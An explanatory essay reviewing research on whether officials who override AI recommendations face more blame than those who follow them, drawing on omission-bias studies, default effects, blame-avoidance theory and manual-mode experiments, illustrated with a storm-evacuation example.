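# AI Recommendations as Defaults and the Blame for Overriding Them

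## How an AI recommendation becomes the default

Judges, caseworkers and other officials increasingly make decisions with advice from an AI system, which they can follow or override. If voters, superiors or courts blame officials more for a failed override than for an equal failure that came from following the AI, officials have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether people assign blame this way, and the answer affects how much human control is worth when a person formally has the last word.

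Suppose a storm is heading for a coastal town, and a minister has until evening to decide whether to evacuate. If the sea wall fails while people are at home, some of them will die. If the town evacuates and the wall holds, the minister will have put thousands of people on the road unnecessarily. The ministry's AI system has processed the forecast and the data on the wall. In version A, it recommends that residents stay put, so a minister who overrides it has to order the evacuation and send buses. In version B, it recommends evacuation, so a minister who overrides it takes no action.

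### Predictions, recommendations and rules

A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as a 15% chance that a wall will fail, while a recommendation is a statement of what the decision-maker should do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) calls the step from one to the other a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and points out that many different recommendations can fit the same prediction.

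*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the arithmetic for choosing between a safe option and a risky one. If E is the loss from a needless evacuation and F is the loss from a flood with people at home, staying put is the better choice as long as the chance of a flood is no higher than E / (E + F). If F is nine times E, the threshold is 10%, and a 15% risk means evacuation. If whoever set up the system put F at only four times E, the threshold is 20%, and the same 15% risk means staying put. Versions A and B could differ only in that ratio, which is a value judgment and can't be derived from the weather data.

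Albright divides decision settings into four steps, from least to most reliant on algorithms. In the first, the minister has no algorithmic information. In the second, the minister sees only the 15% risk estimate. In the third, the minister also sees a recommendation but still decides. In the fourth, a binding rule requires evacuation whenever the risk is above 10%, whatever the minister thinks. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives lending as an everyday example of the third step, where a firm's system predicts non-payment, the firm recommends refusing applicants below some score, and an employee often makes the final decision.

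Most of the argument about blame concerns the third step, since a binding rule leaves the minister nothing to override. The line between the second and third steps is not sharp. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor who sees a high risk score may read it as a recommendation to test the patient, even if nobody wrote one.

### From advice to default

A default is the option that takes effect, or that observers expect, unless someone chooses otherwise. Advice can become a default through how the system works, office procedure, or what other people expect.

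An AI recommendation is most clearly a default when it takes effect unless somebody stops it. Suppose the ministry has connected its AI system to the public alert network, so that the evacuation order goes out at six o'clock unless the minister cancels it. In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) use the term "no-action default" for what happens when no one makes a choice. Such defaults can have a strong effect even when they are very easy to change. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. About twice as many agreed when they had to opt out as when they had to opt in, although they could change the answer with a single mouse click.

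Connecting the system to the alert network also changes what happens if the minister does nothing. In the original version B, doing nothing overrides the AI. With the automatic order in place, the town is evacuated unless the minister overrides the AI by deliberately cancelling the order.

Procedure can have a similar effect on a non-binding recommendation if rejecting it takes more effort than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which suggests the next immigration action to staff. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reported from the department's documents that officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. A rejected recommendation also stays open to change for longer than an accepted one. The group argued that staff have good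 reason to agree with the tool because they have a backlog of cases and targets to meet.

The Home Office describes the tool differently. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information regulator, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. It added that an accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters it in the casework system. In its *Decision notice* (2024), the ICO accepted that IPIC only makes recommendations. But the dispute was about which documents the department had to release, so the notice is weak evidence of how staff behave in practice. The two accounts are also compatible, since an accepted recommendation may need a further step before anything happens, and a rejection may still need more writing. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about how IPIC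 and a second tool process migrants' data.

An official who rejects a recommendation has to explain why, whether or not the override proves right. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this burden as a separate case in their model, and show that if it is heavy enough, an official will accept a recommendation even when certain it is a mistake.

Finally, observers can turn advice into a default by expecting officials to follow it. The United Arab Emirates is a useful case because its AI systems are formally only advisory. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* page lists that system as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards, and *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports the launch of an AI adviser for the Cabinet itself. In January 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general said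 that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). A minister who overrules such an adviser and turns out to be wrong may still be asked why, at least if the recommendation becomes public.

Albright collects anecdotes about the blame for overriding an algorithm. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who went on to commit a lethal crime, and Albright attributes part of the backlash to the mismatch between the bail and the defendant's risk assessment. A school therapist described ignoring a high-risk warning about someone as "you're just going to let them go?" These stories suggest that an algorithm's assessment can become part of the case against an official, but they don't show how much it added, since a lethal crime by someone out on low bail would have caused anger anyway.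 Albright's better evidence comes from Kentucky, where lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, even though bail judges could override them with a few words on the phone.

### Omission, commission and the reference point

Causing an outcome by acting is a commission, and letting it happen is an omission. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm by commission more harshly than equal harm by omission. Psychologists also use the term for a preference to do nothing when any choice might cause harm. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, recommend distinguishing the judgment from the preference because someone can show one without the other. Negativity bias is the tendency to give losses and failures more weight than equal gains and successes.

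These definitions depend on what counts as an act. Feldman and colleagues argue that people often see action as departure from a reference point, the option or outcome they use to judge whether others are better or worse. The reference point can come from past behaviour, social norms, the existing state of affairs, expectations or a default. In version A these sources mostly agree, because staying put is both what the AI recommends and what happens if nobody does anything. In version B they conflict, because a minister who leaves the town alone has physically done nothing but has departed from the recommendation.

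Feldman and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Ritov and Baron that resembles version B. An investment manager proposes to switch an investor's money to another company, and the investor only has to say whether he objects. People attributed the most regret to an investor who objected, kept the old investment and lost money. He had changed nothing but had gone against the adviser. Regret differs from blame, and the adviser was human, so the result is suggestive at best for ministers and AI systems.

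A reference point can also change the decision itself. McLaughlin and Spiess model an extra loss that the decision-maker feels only when an override turns out to be a mistake. They justify it partly on institutional grounds, since a doctor who harms a patient after departing from a recommended procedure can expect closer scrutiny than one who followed it. They also cite loss aversion, the finding that people feel a loss relative to a reference point more strongly than an equal gain.

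In the storm example, F is still nine times E, so a minister with no recommendation would evacuate at any risk above 10%. If losses relative to the recommendation count double, a minister told to stay evacuates only when the risk is above 2/11, or about 18%, while a minister told to evacuate does so at any risk above 1/19, or about 5%. A minister who puts the risk at 12%, after considering everything, including what the AI's advice reveals about the danger, will therefore stay put in version A and evacuate in version B. In version A, this minister follows the AI against their own judgment of what is best for the town. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers could reduce this distortion by having the system give no recommendation when it is least certain.

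Dinner and colleagues used light bulbs to test whether people treat a default as a reference point in this way. They asked 190 people to imagine that a contractor had already fitted one kind of bulb in their home and would swap it for free. When energy-saving bulbs were already fitted, 20.2% of people chose incandescent ones, compared with 43.8% when incandescent bulbs were already fitted. Participants' reports about ease, or about what the contractor seemed to want, did not predict who stayed with the default. Participants also listed more points in favour of the fitted bulb, and listed them earlier, and this pattern did predict who kept it. The exact sizes deserve little weight, because choosing a light bulb is very different from deciding on an evacuation, and an article on the Rotman School of Management website reports that default effects differ a great deal between studies and that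 some defaults changed nothing.

### The four possible results

The minister either follows the AI's recommendation or overrides it, and the decision turns out well or badly. Each of the four combinations raises a different question about blame or credit.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **AI followed** | A: the town stays and the wall holds. B: the town leaves and the flood comes. How much credit does the minister receive for agreeing? | A: the town stays and floods. B: the town leaves and the wall holds. How much blame does the minister receive, given that the AI recommended it? |
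| **AI overridden** | A: the town leaves and the flood comes. B: the town stays and the wall holds. How much credit does the minister receive for knowing better? | A: the town leaves and the wall holds. B: the town stays and floods. How much blame does the minister receive for going against the AI? |

The useful comparison is between the minister who followed the AI in version A and the minister who overrode it in version B, when the wall fails in both. Both left people at home, and both towns suffered the same harm. If people look only at physical acts, they should blame the two ministers equally. A gap in blame would mean that people measure each minister against the recommendation, or that they take the recommendation as evidence the second minister should have heeded. Comparing the two bad outcomes within one version would be a mistake, because the harms differ. In version A, following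 the AI wrongly means a flooded town and overriding it wrongly means a wasted evacuation, and people will presumably blame the minister more for the flood whatever the AI recommended.

The storm is a convenient example partly because everyone can see whether the wall held. In many real decisions, some mistakes stay hidden. McKay explains that a lender finds out when an approved loan goes bad, but never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Similarly, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done if released. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect officials in such settings to be penalized more for taking a risk against cautious advice than for being cautious against lenient advice.

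Different answers to the questions in the table lead to three positions. The first is that people see the AI's recommendation as the normal course and an override as a deliberate act, so officials get extra blame when an override fails and too little credit to make up for it when one succeeds. The second is that following the AI doesn't protect officials, because people hold them responsible either way and may also accuse them of abdication for handing over a judgment they were expected to make in person. The third is that officials gain credit by deviating, since agreeing with a machine does little to show that they are good at their job.

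## The case that overriding is blamed as an act

The case of judges shows most clearly why a failed override might attract extra blame. Surden (2019), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that judges have an incentive not to override automated recommendations. In Surden's scenario, which Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) quote in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score, and the defendant commits a crime. Critics can then hold a "seemingly precise prediction score in the record" against the judge. A judge who follows the recommendation is safer and can "always point to the numerical risk score as a justification".

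Surden finds this troubling partly because the scores look more precise than they are. Accountability also shifts from the judge to the system, and from the public sector to a private company if one owns the system. Ozer and colleagues, whose survey experiments did not support the scenario, explain why an official might still feel the pressure. Officials who accept bad advice can pass some of the blame to the algorithm, but they have to explain themselves if they reject good advice.

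Judges have reason to fear blame for a release. In The Marshall Project's *I Set a Defendant Free And Got Blamed When He Raped Someone* (2017), a judge from King County, Washington, writes that a judge's photograph next to a felon's on the front page is "bad news every time". There is some sign that an algorithm can draw criticism too. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017) describes a risk tool that turns nine factors into a score for judges. It reports that a miscalculation had "ended in murder" and quotes a critic of algorithms "that no one really understands". Neither story shows how people would have treated the same judge if the score had been different.

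Surden's scenario is also persuasive partly because it makes an uneven comparison. The judge who follows the high score and detains the defendant is safe from blame largely because a needless detention stays hidden, with or without an algorithm. A fairer comparison is between two judges who each released a defendant who then committed a crime, one after a low score and the other after a high score.

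Ozer and colleagues also cite the legal scholar John Danaher on the pressure to comply, but *The Threat of Algocracy* is mainly about whether people can understand the algorithms. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He doubts that human review can fix the problem, since many algorithms are too complex for a reviewer to follow, and courts would depend on experts whom they lack the confidence to challenge. A plausible inference from his argument is that a judge who can't say where a score went wrong will struggle to defend overriding it, and so will be open to blame.

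### The argument step by step

The full case for this position runs as follows.

1. People judge harm by commission more harshly than equal harm by omission.
2. People treat following an AI recommendation as an omission, and overriding it as a commission.
3. So when a decision turns out badly, people blame an official who overrode the AI more than one who followed it.
4. Any extra credit for a successful override is smaller than the extra blame for a failed one.
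5. Officials foresee this and care about it.
6. So officials sometimes follow the AI when they think it is wrong.

Psychologists have tested step 1 directly, and it holds up fairly well. Step 5 has direct support from experiments on people who expected punishment or had to justify themselves, but they were not officials and had no AI advising them. Step 2 is an inference by analogy. Step 4 rests mostly on a theory about politicians and on mixed evidence about good outcomes. Steps 3 and 6 follow from the others, but researchers can also test them separately.

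An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the argument relies on step 4. In this example, both mistakes do equal harm and the official cares only about reputation. A failed override loses the official 10 points, a failure from following the AI loses 6, and a success earns 3 either way. If the official thinks the AI is wrong with probability q, the expected score is 3q − 10(1 − q) for overriding and 3(1 − q) − 6q for following. Overriding scores higher only if q is above 13/22, or about 59%, so an official who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong will follow it anyway.

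If a successful override earned 7 points instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 50% and the distortion would disappear, because the four extra points of credit would cancel the four extra points of blame. The threshold would also be 50% if every failure lost 10 points and every success earned 3. So a public that reacts more strongly to failure than to success gives officials no reason to favor the AI's recommendation unless it also treats failed overrides differently from failures that come from following the AI.

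### Harm by act and harm by omission

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students stories in which someone, with the same intention, either causes harm or lets it happen. In one story John, a club tennis player, has dinner with the professional Ivan Lendl the night before they meet in a final. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both endings, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

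In a second story, Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, who lives in her town. Depending on the ending, she either tells the police that the other driver caused it or tells them nothing. The students rated John and Ellen on a scale from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 and wrote down their reasons. They saw the different endings side by side, so they could see that the intention had not changed.

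Students often rated the harmful omission as less immoral anyway, and this went together with a belief that omissions don't cause outcomes. In further experiments, Spranca and colleagues found that people's judgments depended on three things that usually separate acts from omissions: physical movement, whether the harm had some other obvious cause, and whether it would have happened if the person had been absent or ignorant.

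Spranca and colleagues think it is usually reasonable to judge omissions more leniently than acts, because omissions often come from ignorance, take less effort and reflect weaker motives. They think people go wrong by staying lenient when none of these reasons applies. Some philosophers disagree and think the distinction between acts and omissions matters in itself. An official worried about blame can ignore this dispute, because unfair blame damages a career as much as fair blame does.

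Students in the original study may have reacted to seeing the endings side by side, whereas voters usually see only one decision and one result. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the experiment online with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending per story. People still rated the act as more immoral than the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. They also awarded the victim more compensation when an act caused the harm, by 0.53 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.40 in the witness story.

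A gap of 0.45 is moderate. If the ratings follow a bell curve and people who read about the act are randomly paired with people who read about the omission, the person who read about the act will give the harsher rating in about five of every eight pairs, compared with four if there were no gap.

The replication also shows why some of this gap may not carry over to officials. Participants thought people who acted had intended the harm more than people who kept quiet. In the witness story, the gap in perceived intent was 0.58, larger than the gap in immorality, so participants may have been lenient partly because they thought a silent Ellen meant less harm. Ellen's act is also a lie to the police, and some of the extra condemnation is presumably for lying.

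*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where g is again a gap in standard deviations. The interval runs from a slight tendency to a strong one. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. This fits the argument about officials, since step 1 is about how observers judge.

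Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more readily than null ones, gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most of the corrections. Some evidence suggested that its size depends on a person's role responsibility, although the meta-analysis had too few studies to settle this. More evidence would be useful because ministers and judges have jobs that require them to decide, whereas John had not been made responsible for Ivan's diet.

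The larger difference between these experiments and officials' decisions is that the characters in the experiments are malicious. John wants Ivan to be ill, and Ellen wants the wrong driver to take the blame. An official who mistakenly overrides an AI system is usually trying to prevent harm. People may well be more lenient about well-meant omissions than well-meant acts, but these two stories can't establish that.

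### Choosing an omission to avoid punishment

Step 5 holds only if officials anticipate blame and adjust their decisions to it. To test whether people do this, DeScioli and colleagues used a money game, which Jonathan Baron discusses in *Is the act-omission distinction strategic* (2011). One player, the owner, starts with a dollar. A second player, the taker, has 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents and taking 90 cents. If the taker lets the time run out, the computer takes the whole dollar from the owner, keeps 15 cents as a penalty and gives the taker the other 85.

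Letting the time run out is therefore worse for both players than taking 90 cents. Neither a purely selfish taker nor one who cares about the owner should ever do it. In half of the experiment, however, a third player with nothing at stake could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker at no cost to themselves.

| Taker's behaviour | Taker gets | Owner gets | Share of takers, no punisher | Share of takers, punisher present | Average deduction |
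|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 10 cents | 10¢ | 90¢ | 8% | 3% | 2.8¢ |
| Takes 90 cents | 90¢ | 10¢ | 64% | 46% | 20.8¢ |
| Lets the time run out | 85¢ | 0¢ | 28% | 51% | 14.4¢ |

The share of takers who let the time run out rose from 28% to 51% when someone could punish them. They were right to expect leniency. After the average deduction, a taker who let the time run out kept 70.6 cents, compared with 69.2 cents for one who took 90. The taker gained about one cent by letting the time run out, and the owner lost another 10.

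A follow-up experiment helps rule out the possibility that people just liked the 85-cent outcome. Takers could get it only by choosing it. Few did so, with or without a punisher, and punishers deducted an average of 29.9 cents out of a possible 30. In a second version of the main game, which added an even split, the threat of punishment again raised the share of takers who let the time run out, from 21% to 49%.

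The uninvolved punishers thought that letting the time run out was less wrong than taking 90 cents, but the owners, who had lost the money, saw no significant difference. This complicates the argument about officials. If politics works the same way, a minister who lets a town flood may get some leniency from voters elsewhere but none from the people whose homes flooded.

Baron doubted that the game showed much about omissions. A taker who lets the time run out might have been confused, distracted or undecided, so observers can't tell what the taker intended. Takers may have let it run out to buy an excuse. Baron also pointed out that people show omission bias about vaccination, even though they are more likely to be punished for failing to vaccinate than for vaccinating. Fear of punishment can't explain that bias.

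Baron's deepest objection is that the explanation moves the bias without removing it. Even if takers choose omissions only because punishers punish omissions less, the punishers still judge a worse outcome more leniently when it comes from an omission. Baron couldn't see how to explain that without assuming a bias somewhere in the system.

This matters a great deal for a theory of moral psychology but less for the argument about AI, because a judge who expects the public to punish overrides has a reason to avoid them, wherever the public's attitude comes from. The point about hidden intention is a stronger objection to that argument, because a judge who follows a risk score has read it and signed an order, and can't easily claim to have run out of time. The game is a better model of a caseworker with a long backlog who accepts every recommendation, or of a minister who lets an automatic evacuation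 order go out at six o'clock.

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied a choice closer to a government decision. They asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market, and varied its risks, its benefits and whether it was already on sale. People tolerated less risk from a drug that was not yet on sale, and less when they felt accountable for their decision. When a drug not yet on sale carried a moderate or high risk, accountable people were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more lives than it took.

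Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to loss aversion and the wish of accountable people to avoid blame from those who lose out, two forces that strengthen each other. Patients harmed by a new drug can complain about its approval, but it is much harder to identify the patients whom a rejected drug would have saved. An official with an AI recommendation can easily shift responsibility to it, so the study gives some support to step 5. But the participants had no such recommendation, and they clung to the status quo.

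Accountability can also push people in different directions. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested a model which predicts that people who know their audience's views, and have not already committed themselves, will take a position the audience will accept. On that model, an official whose superiors expect compliance with the AI will comply, but voters who distrust machines would give the official a reason to override it.

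### Why people stay with defaults

An official may follow the AI's default for reasons unrelated to blame, the simplest of which is effort. A caseworker who must write an explanation for every rejection, as the Home Office requires with IPIC, saves time by accepting the recommendation. This explains a good deal of compliance, but it gives observers no reason to blame caseworkers who do make the effort to override. The requirement affects blame only indirectly, by creating a written record that an inquiry could later examine.

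People also treat a default as a hint that whoever set it thought it was a good choice. An AI recommendation makes this endorsement explicit. If the system is usually right, people can reasonably see an override as a sign of bad judgment, much as they would if a minister ignored the chief engineer. Danaher mentions that in teams of humans and chess computers, top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer.

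This kind of blame does not depend on the difference between acts and omissions. A minister who ignored advice would be blamed whether the advice was to evacuate and the minister did nothing, or the advice was to stay and the minister sent buses. It therefore offers another way to reach step 3 without step 2. But the blame should then grow or shrink with the system's track record, and an equally reliable human adviser should produce the same effect, so the effect would not be specific to defaults.

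The third explanation, loss relative to a reference point, bears most directly on omission bias. Spranca and colleagues illustrate it with two investors. Paul considers selling his stock but keeps it, and would have done better to sell. George sells his stock and would have done better to keep it. George feels worse because he compares his result with what he would have had by doing nothing, while Paul tends to see his result as the expected one.

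If the AI's recommendation takes the place of doing nothing, a failed override looks like a loss, because the official gave up the good outcome that the recommendation would have produced. A failure from following the AI looks like a missed gain. If people count losses double, the failed override gets 2 points of blame and the failure from following gets 1. Likewise, successfully following the AI earns 2 points of credit because it avoids a loss, while a successful override earns 1 because it is a gain. With these numbers, an official has to be more than two-thirds sure that the AI is wrong before overriding it is worthwhile.

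The evidence fits the first half of this prediction better than the second. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged an act worse than an omission when both led to the worse outcome. When both led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. Spranca and colleagues found no reversal, but they cite earlier work in which people expected more joy from a good result if they had acted to bring it about. If successful acts earn enough extra credit, it would cancel the extra blame for failed ones.

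### Blame and credit in politics

Step 4 has a long history in political science. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, and attributed this to voters' negativity bias. Estimates of the size of that bias came later.

According to Weaver, politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, shift responsibility to others, or join the popular side once others have taken a position. These choices differ from what they would do if they mainly wanted good policy or as much credit as possible. They will even give up discretion that offers important chances to claim credit.

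This last prediction comes closest to the problem of AI advice. A minister who thinks the AI is wrong about the sea wall could override it and might get credit for saving the town. On Weaver's theory, the minister may give up that chance to avoid blame for an unnecessary evacuation. A minister who wanted even more protection from blame could adopt a rule that requires evacuation above a fixed level of risk. There would then be no override to criticize, although people could still criticize the rule.

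An AI system also looks like a useful scapegoat for a minister, because it has no voters of its own and can't publicly criticize the minister. But a scapegoat helps only if the public accepts it, and the public may not, since the minister probably chose the system or at least agreed to use it. Weaver's theory explains why politicians would want to shift blame, but not whether they could shift it to an algorithm.

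The theory also doesn't specify which choice a nervous politician will regard as safe. As the reputation example showed, a heavy penalty for failure favours following the AI only if a failed override is punished more than a failure from following. Weaver's politicians will follow the recommendation if they think it is safer to do so, and step 2 has to supply the reason for thinking that.

### From doing nothing to following advice

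Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. In the main omission experiments, a person omits to act by keeping quiet or letting a timer run out. A judge who follows a risk score still has to act by signing an order, and signing an order to detain the defendant takes the same physical effort as signing one to release them.

In Surden's scenario, a judge who follows the high score locks someone up, which most people would call an act, while a judge who overrides it lets someone go. The school therapist in Albright's anecdote also spoke of an override as letting someone go. If people blame that choice heavily, it can't be because it looks more like an act than following the score does.

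The features that Spranca and colleagues identified allow a more careful check of the analogy. The judge's two options involve equal physical movement, while the movement involved in the minister's depends on what the AI recommended. The presence of another obvious cause favours the argument, since people can attribute a failure to the AI if the official followed it, but not if the official overrode it.

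How the system works determines what would have happened in the official's absence. With the automatic evacuation order, following the AI is very close to a true omission, because the town would have emptied even if the minister had been absent. If the AI only gives advice, no order goes out until the minister issues one. The case for extra blame for overriding is therefore much stronger for systems that act by default than for the advisory systems that most of the argument is about.

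Tetlock and Boettger's study shows how the analogy could fail in practice. If an AI system recommended approving a new drug that would save many lives but harm a few identifiable patients, the blame-averse official in step 6 would follow the recommendation. The accountable people in the study preferred to leave such drugs off the market. Both choices come from a desire to avoid blame, but they differ because the official's reference point is the recommendation, while theirs was the existing situation.

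The same conflict arises in version B of the storm, where the AI recommends evacuation and the minister overrides it by leaving the town alone. Baron and Ritov varied the value of the existing situation separately from whether the worse outcome came from an act or an omission, and people still judged the harmful act more harshly. If that carries over, people should judge the minister's override in version B as leniently as they judge other omissions. Ritov and Baron's experiment with the investor who objected to a switch suggests the opposite, but it measured regret, which is a poor substitute for blame here. Jamison and colleagues found in their replication that people blamed John and Ellen more for acting, yet expected them to feel more regret if they had kept quiet.

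## The case that following the AI gives no protection

Suppose the sea wall fails in version A, and the minister who followed the AI's recommendation to keep residents at home has to explain the deaths to an inquiry. If people treat following the AI as an omission, saying "the system advised it" should reduce the blame. The opposing view is that this answer won't help, for three reasons. Voters chose the minister to use judgment, so the minister would be admitting to having handed that job to the AI. The minister also had the power to override the AI and didn't use it. Finally, the public may accept AI as an aid to politicians but doesn't want it to decide for them.

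### Abdication

The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat criticised colleagues for drafting parliamentary speeches with ChatGPT and warned that elected representatives should not outsource their judgment to machines, according to *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article about public opinion in the UK and Japan. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) argue more generally in *Democracy by algorithm?* that parliaments get their legitimacy from visible representation and accountability as well as from good results. Citizens therefore need to see "a legible human chain of responsibility", which an AI system doesn't supply even if it is accurate.

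An official can follow a recommendation without abdicating, though. A minister who questions the engineers, studies the flood estimate and then agrees with the AI has made a judgment, unlike one who signs without reading. The two decisions look identical from outside, so the careful minister needs some record of their thinking. This limits the argument. It gives officials a reason to examine recommendations and write down their own reasoning, but they can do both without ever overriding the AI. The argument does suggest that Surden's judge is wrong to rely on pointing to the risk score. In experiments by Ozer and colleagues, people who generally trust elites gave extra blame to a judge who seemed to abdicate by agreeing with an algorithm.

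Some philosophers have argued that AI can create responsibility gaps, where nobody had enough control to deserve blame for a harm. Ordinary people seem much less hesitant to blame someone. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in which people in the US, Japan and Germany were willing to hold humans responsible for harm caused by AI systems under their supervision, with very little difference between the countries. Danaher has warned that the desire to blame somebody can lead people to blame those who don't deserve it, so a minister who followed the AI could be blamed even if the philosophers are right.

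Public bodies can't easily avoid blame by using an algorithm either. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had. These results may not apply to individual caseworkers, who can say that management imposed the tool, whereas an organisation has fewer others to blame.

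Other experiments point the opposite way. A laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, *Hiding behind machines*, found that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. In one story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and its human user 45, so the user still received considerable blame. These results suggest that people will sometimes blame a machine, at least when the human has no public duty to decide in person.

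### The power to take control

People may also blame officials for not using their power to override the AI. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. A manual mode lets a person take control back from the AI. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes the experiments in some detail.

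The researchers first asked 97 Americans to choose between two self-driving cars, identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most people wanted the manual mode, even though they had read that the car drove better than a human.

Next, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a self-driving car in 2035. The car swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. On seven-point scales, participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, their own anger, and the liability of owner and manufacturer. They condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. Both groups held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but the gap was smaller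 in the manual-mode group. People who owned cars with some autonomous features gave similar answers.

Further experiments in Norway moved the question to medicine and finance:

- A robot surgeon mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour, and the patient dies.
- An AI radiologist misses an early cancer.
- A financial planner leaves a widow's money to a stock-picking AI, which puts all of it into a company that goes bankrupt within hours.

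In each case, people again shifted blame toward the human when there was a manual mode. Arnestad and colleagues report that people assign this extra responsibility even when the human lacks the time or ability to take control. If that applies to government, a minister who sees the AI's recommendation two minutes before the deadline may get little sympathy for having had no time to check it.

To find out why, the researchers gave 454 Americans a story in which a self-driving car injures a child. Some read that the AI made as many mistakes as human drivers, others that it made fewer. A manual mode made people see the human as more of a cause of the accident and made it easier to imagine the human preventing it, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. Both were associated with more blame. People blamed the human even when the AI was the safer driver, apparently because they thought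 a person could have done better at that moment. In the storm example, anyone can imagine the buses arriving in time, and the AI's excellent record in previous storms doesn't make that harder to imagine.

Dinerstein adds a parallel from aviation, where people have faced liability both for using an autopilot and for not using one. This is a clear example of being "blamed either way," although the cases presumably involved different facts.

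In both versions of each story in the manual-mode experiments, the AI was in control, and the only difference was whether the owner could have chosen manual mode. The result suggests that an official who receives advice will get more blame for a failure than one who applies a binding rule. The experiments didn't test how much blame an owner would get for taking the wheel and crashing. Some of the extra blame may also have been for choosing the autonomous mode, a choice the other owner didn't have.

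Officials may not notice how exposed to blame they are when their power to override an AI is only nominal. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and an AI system blocked those it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to pick a response or reject them all, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants left with one response felt less responsible than everyone else, but having two, four or six made no significant difference.

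The people with one response could still reject it, but they felt less responsible anyway. Observers in the manual-mode experiments, by contrast, blamed people for options they couldn't realistically use. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is loose. But if both results carry over to government, an official whose veto is mostly nominal will feel less responsible than the public thinks they are. Officials respond to the blame they expect, so they might follow the AI for protection even if following it gave them none.

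### Sharing a mistake with a machine

When an official follows a bad recommendation, both the official and the AI have made a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied how people divide blame when a human and a machine both err. In their stories, a car with a main driver and a backup driver, each either a human or a machine, kills a pedestrian. When the main driver stayed on a deadly course and the backup driver failed to intervene, people blamed the human more than the machine.

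The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies, and about 11 when participants read something resembling a newspaper article. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was under 3 points. The gap ran in the same direction each time, but the small gap in the national sample is a better guide to public opinion.

People also blamed the machine less when a human was supervising it. In one study, they gave a fully automated car (or its maker) a rating of 75.6 for failing to swerve, but 59.5 if a human was supposed to be monitoring it. Awad and colleagues see a similar pattern in the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016. Neither the car nor the driver braked for a truck, yet the press focused on the driver, including on a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for the rumour.

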